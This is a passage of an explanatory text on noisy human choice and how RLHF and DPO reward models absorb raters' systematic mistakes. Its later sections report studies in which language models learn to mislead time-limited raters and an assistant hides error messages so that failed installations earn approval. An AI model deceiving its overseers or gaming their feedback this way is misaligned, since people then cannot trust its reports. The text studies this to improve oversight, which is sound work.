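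Noisy coding offers another explanation. On this view, people perceive amounts of money imprecisely and pull each impression towards the amounts they usually encounter, much as in Gabaix and Laibson's model of delayed rewards. If the errors are proportional to the amount, an amount x typically seems to be worth a constant times x^γ, where

γ = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Here σ² is the variance of the logarithms of the amounts the person expects, and ν² is the variance of the error on the same scale.

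If σ² is four times ν², then γ is 0.8. Suppose a person must choose between a certain £10 and an even chance of £22. The £22 typically seems only 2.2^0.8, or 1.88, times as large as the £10. An even chance of it therefore seems worth less than £10, so the person usually takes the certain amount and gives up £1 on average. An economist who ignored the noise would estimate the exponent of the person's utility function as 0.8.

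The calculation shows that noisy coding can imitate caution, but it doesn't show that noisy coding explains most people's caution. An observer could test that explanation by making the amounts easier to compare or by changing the range of amounts the person has recently seen. Either change should alter γ but leave a stable preference for certainty unchanged. Another test replaces the even chance of £22 with a certain payment of half of £22. This keeps the calculation the same but removes the risk, so caution can't explain choosing the £10.

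An assistant investing money for this person needs to know whether they dislike uncertainty or only misjudge the amounts. In the first case it should respect their preference and choose the £10, and in the second it should choose the gamble.

### Separating samples from other noise

A sample budget explains probability matching well, and it also explains why someone might apply the same randomly chosen rule to several answers. It doesn't explain why people are almost perfectly consistent when one gamble is clearly better, and explaining exploration also requires an account of what the person hopes to learn. Most of the variability in the striped-pattern task remains random error for now, but it arises mainly while people combine evidence rather than at the final choice, where the Boltzmann model usually places it.

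Repeating identical choices with different amounts of thinking time would help separate the remaining explanations. If people average independent samples, four times as many samples should roughly double the fitted β, as calculated earlier. The frequency of slips in the final choice should change much less, and a fixed wrong rule should keep producing the same mistakes. The experimenter would need to check that people used the extra time to think, for instance by measuring whether they took longer to respond.

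Researchers could then ask a second question that depends on the same information. Someone who reuses a sample should make related errors on both questions, while slips in the two final choices should be unrelated. For gambles, researchers should also check whether the person's apparent attitude to risk changes when they have more time. If they still choose the certain £10 after carefully comparing the amounts and working out the averages, it is more reasonable to conclude that they want the certainty.

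## Human comparisons used to train language models

Developers of language models now rely heavily on the Boltzmann model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these picks to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model is often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

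### What the training formula does with a mistake

The reward model assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option form of the Boltzmann model, with β set to 1. Training looks for the scores r that minimize

Loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

where the sum covers every rating. Suppose many raters compare answers A and B, and a share q of them pick B. If d is the score of B minus the score of A, the average loss is

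q log(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − q) log(1 + exp(d))

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = q, so the fitted scores reproduce the observed share. If 63% of raters pick B, then B's score is log(0.63 / 0.37), or 0.53, higher than A's. The gap is the same whether those raters prefer B or most of them overlooked the same flaw in it. Independent slips by raters who usually pick the better answer shrink the gap but preserve the order, while a mistake that most raters share reverses the order.

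When there are more than two answers and each can have its own score, the model ranks them by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, and notes that the usual approach treats conflicting judgments as noisy measurements of one shared standard.

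A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), has no separate reward model but keeps the same assumption. Suppose developers reward a language model for high scores and penalize it, with strength τ, for moving away from its original policy π₀. The best policy is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / τ)

Rearranging this gives r(y) = τ log(π(y) / π₀(y)) plus a constant, which cancels when two answers are compared. DPO puts this expression into the loss above and trains the language model directly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) compares seven training methods, four of which assume the Bradley–Terry model.

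Under the same formula, training can magnify a small error. If τ is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to write A or B, a gap of 0.53 makes the trained model about 200 times as likely to write B as A.

### A bug that most raters miss

A rater with limited time might check a few claims or lines of code, then stop and judge the rest by how it reads. Suppose two programs of 20 lines do the same job, except that program B has a bug in one line. The rater has time to check six lines of B, chosen at random, and so finds the bug 30% of the time. Raters who find it always pick program A. B is better laid out, so 90% of those who don't find the bug pick B:

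P(picks B) = 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%

All the raters want a program that works, but the reward model gives the broken one a higher score. Collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of 63% more precise. Replacing each set of ratings with its majority vote makes the problem worse, and Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this. The table shows the results for many pairs of programs like these.

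| Raters per pair | Majority picks the buggy program | Its lead in the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.8 |
| 11 | 82% | 1.5 |
| 101 | 99.6% | 5.5 |

Most choices would favor the correct program if raters found the bug more than 44% of the time. Below that rate, most would favor the buggy one, which violates Skalse and Abate's condition for the Boltzmann model to correctly identify the preferred option.

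A developer with a budget model could draw a different conclusion from the same votes. If B had no bug, its layout would win 90% of the votes. A would then get only 10%, but it actually gets 37%, which suggests that some raters noticed a serious problem with B. To draw this conclusion, however, the developer would have to know how much the layout matters, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

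### Raters with a few minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested raters under time limits. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. The study compared outputs from small language models before and after RLHF. For the questions, it used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences.

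| Task | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lower effort doesn't explain the programming result.

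The students' checking of programs closely resembled a search with a small budget. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore trained the programming model with a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Passing these two tests correlated at 0.59 with the students' judgments, while actual correctness correlated at 0.49. Different students' judgments correlated with each other at only 0.63, so the two-test rule matched a student's judgment nearly as well as a second student did. Wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote before RLHF, but some passed every test the students tried afterwards.

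Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original experiment's code. They found that the training procedure had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models never received the passages. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could improve its score only by making its answers sound correct. When they reran the general-reward version with full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original.

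The critics found that the procedure had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism concerns how the models learned, not how well people judged the results. Even before RLHF, raters approved 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs, which is evidence that people working under these time limits miss many errors.

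### Raters who contradict themselves

Asking the same person twice shows how much of a rating is random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. If we ignore ties and treat each choice as an independent draw with the same odds, people pick their usual favorite about 80% of the time. But a rater who misses the same bug on both days counts as consistent, so repeating comparisons doesn't reveal mistakes that a rater makes both times.

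Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the inconsistencies are partly systematic. They looked for cases where one person had rated the same or similar content more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

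PluriHarms, a collection of people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, includes three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

These differences don't fully cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

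Ghafouri and colleagues argue that lack of effort doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and they vary with wording and type of content. Demographic, psychological and behavioral measures hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. The researchers also doubt that a more detailed noise model would be enough, because it would treat an answer from someone with no opinion the same as an opinion that depends on the wording.

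Limited search could explain some of the tilt towards low harm scores, since a person who doesn't work out what a technical request is for will probably rate it as harmless. It doesn't explain the ratings of "Hello", which has no hidden purpose to work out. The scale may also contribute, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

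### Raters who see only part of what happened

Giving raters more time doesn't help if they can't see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points to the rater and a failed one is worth −5. When the log shows no errors, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, so they value the result at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. The rater therefore values a failed installation 12 points higher when the assistant hides the error message (7 instead of −5).

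In Lang and colleagues' model, raters follow the Boltzmann rule but apply it to the value they expect given what they can see, so their random errors average out around the wrong value. Lang and colleagues prove that if what raters see depends only on what happened, and training on their choices produces a policy that isn't truly the best, the assistant will make its results look better than they are, give up some real value to make a good impression (for instance, by filling the log with unnecessary detail), or do both.

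Developers who know what raters believe can correct for some of this. In small experiments, Lang and colleagues improved an assistant's performance by modeling those beliefs. But the correction can be incomplete. If raters only ever see a clean log, developers can infer the 7 points from their choices, but not how those points divide between success and hidden failure. Values of 8.75 for success and 0 for hidden failure would give the same 7 points as values of 10 and −5.

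Someone who has the full log but reads only the first page may make the same choices as someone who was given only that page. Extra time would help only the person with the full log.

### Close calls and hidden differences

An even split between two answers may mean that they are about equally good, or that the difference is hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this by giving each comparison its own β and adding a term η for habits such as favoring a familiar format:

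log-odds of picking A over B = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

In the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.4 points with a β of 1 gives a 60–40 split, and so does a difference of 4 points with a β of 0.1. The model treats both as small differences.

When some pairs are harder to compare than others, a model can rank a worse option first even if most raters choose correctly in every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A is a correct but complicated program that raters find hard to compare with either of the others, while B and C are short and easy to compare. Raters pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. B then wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

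No set of scores can reproduce these three results exactly. If the log-odds were differences between scores, they would sum to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, but here they sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2.

Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data covered 32 models and about 15,000 votes. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. Chance would produce a share this large less than 1% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore doesn't fit exactly, but the misfit is small. Xing notes that combining different prompts and different people could also create loops, so the result isn't specific evidence of limited attention.

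Xing also proves that votes alone can't separate value, attention and habit. With suitable values of η, any set of rewards fits the data.

### What each remedy assumes

Giving each rater their own β assumes that raters differ in how reliably they pick the better answer. Liu and colleagues describe several methods of this kind, including some that let a rater's β vary with the type of prompt. These methods can reduce the influence of careless raters, but a positive β always makes the better answer the more likely choice. In the hidden-bug example, every rater picks the buggy program 63% of the time, so no set of positive β values ranks the correct program higher.

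*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for each piece of feedback. A low β reduces the influence of a doubtful rating, which helps if the reward model can learn from better evidence elsewhere. Without such evidence, a low β can make the learned rewards less accurate. With β set to 0.1, for example, the reward model has to give the buggy program a lead of 5.3 points to explain the same 63%.

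Using response times assumes that quick choices reflect strong preferences. But a rater who misses a bug may choose quickly because of the layout, so wrong choices could look like the strongest preferences. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested response times on MultiPref, a set of comparisons of language-model answers by 227 people. They ranked each person's choices by speed and trained a reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. This didn't help, perhaps because raters also had to answer other questions and explain their choices, which obscured how long the choice itself took. Standard datasets also don't yet record response times, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

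Agreement between raters worked better as a measure of strength, raising the score on a separate test of reward models by 3 percentage points. But this assumes that raters don't tend to miss the same errors. In the hidden-bug example, four raters unanimously pick the buggy program 16% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time, so giving more weight to unanimous votes would make the mistake worse.

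Giving raters more time or better tools helps only if they could find the flaw by looking harder. If a tool raised the chance of finding the bug from 30% to 60%, then 64% of raters would pick the correct program, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model would rank the two programs correctly. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses such a tool for judging whether an AI assistant's answers leak private information. Raters submit their own judgment, then see an AI-generated list of what each answer contains and can revise their judgment. This order keeps the tool from influencing the first judgment, but if the list omits the same details that the raters missed, it would not correct their mistakes.

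An explicit budget model assumes that developers know what raters check and when they stop, but it predicts how mistakes change with difficulty. For example, a rater who can check six lines would find the bug 30% of the time in a 20-line program but only 15% of the time in a 40-line one. Developers could test this by planting known bugs in programs of different lengths.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested an explicit search-budget model on language-model preference data. Of the models applied to such data, Xing's comes closest, but it represents difficulty with a multiplier and doesn't describe what a rater checks or when they stop. Wen and colleagues' two-test rule is closer to a search budget, but they used it to train a model rather than to infer what the students valued. Data like that in *PrivacyAlign* would suit a test of a search-budget model, because the changes raters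 make after seeing the list suggest what they missed the first time.
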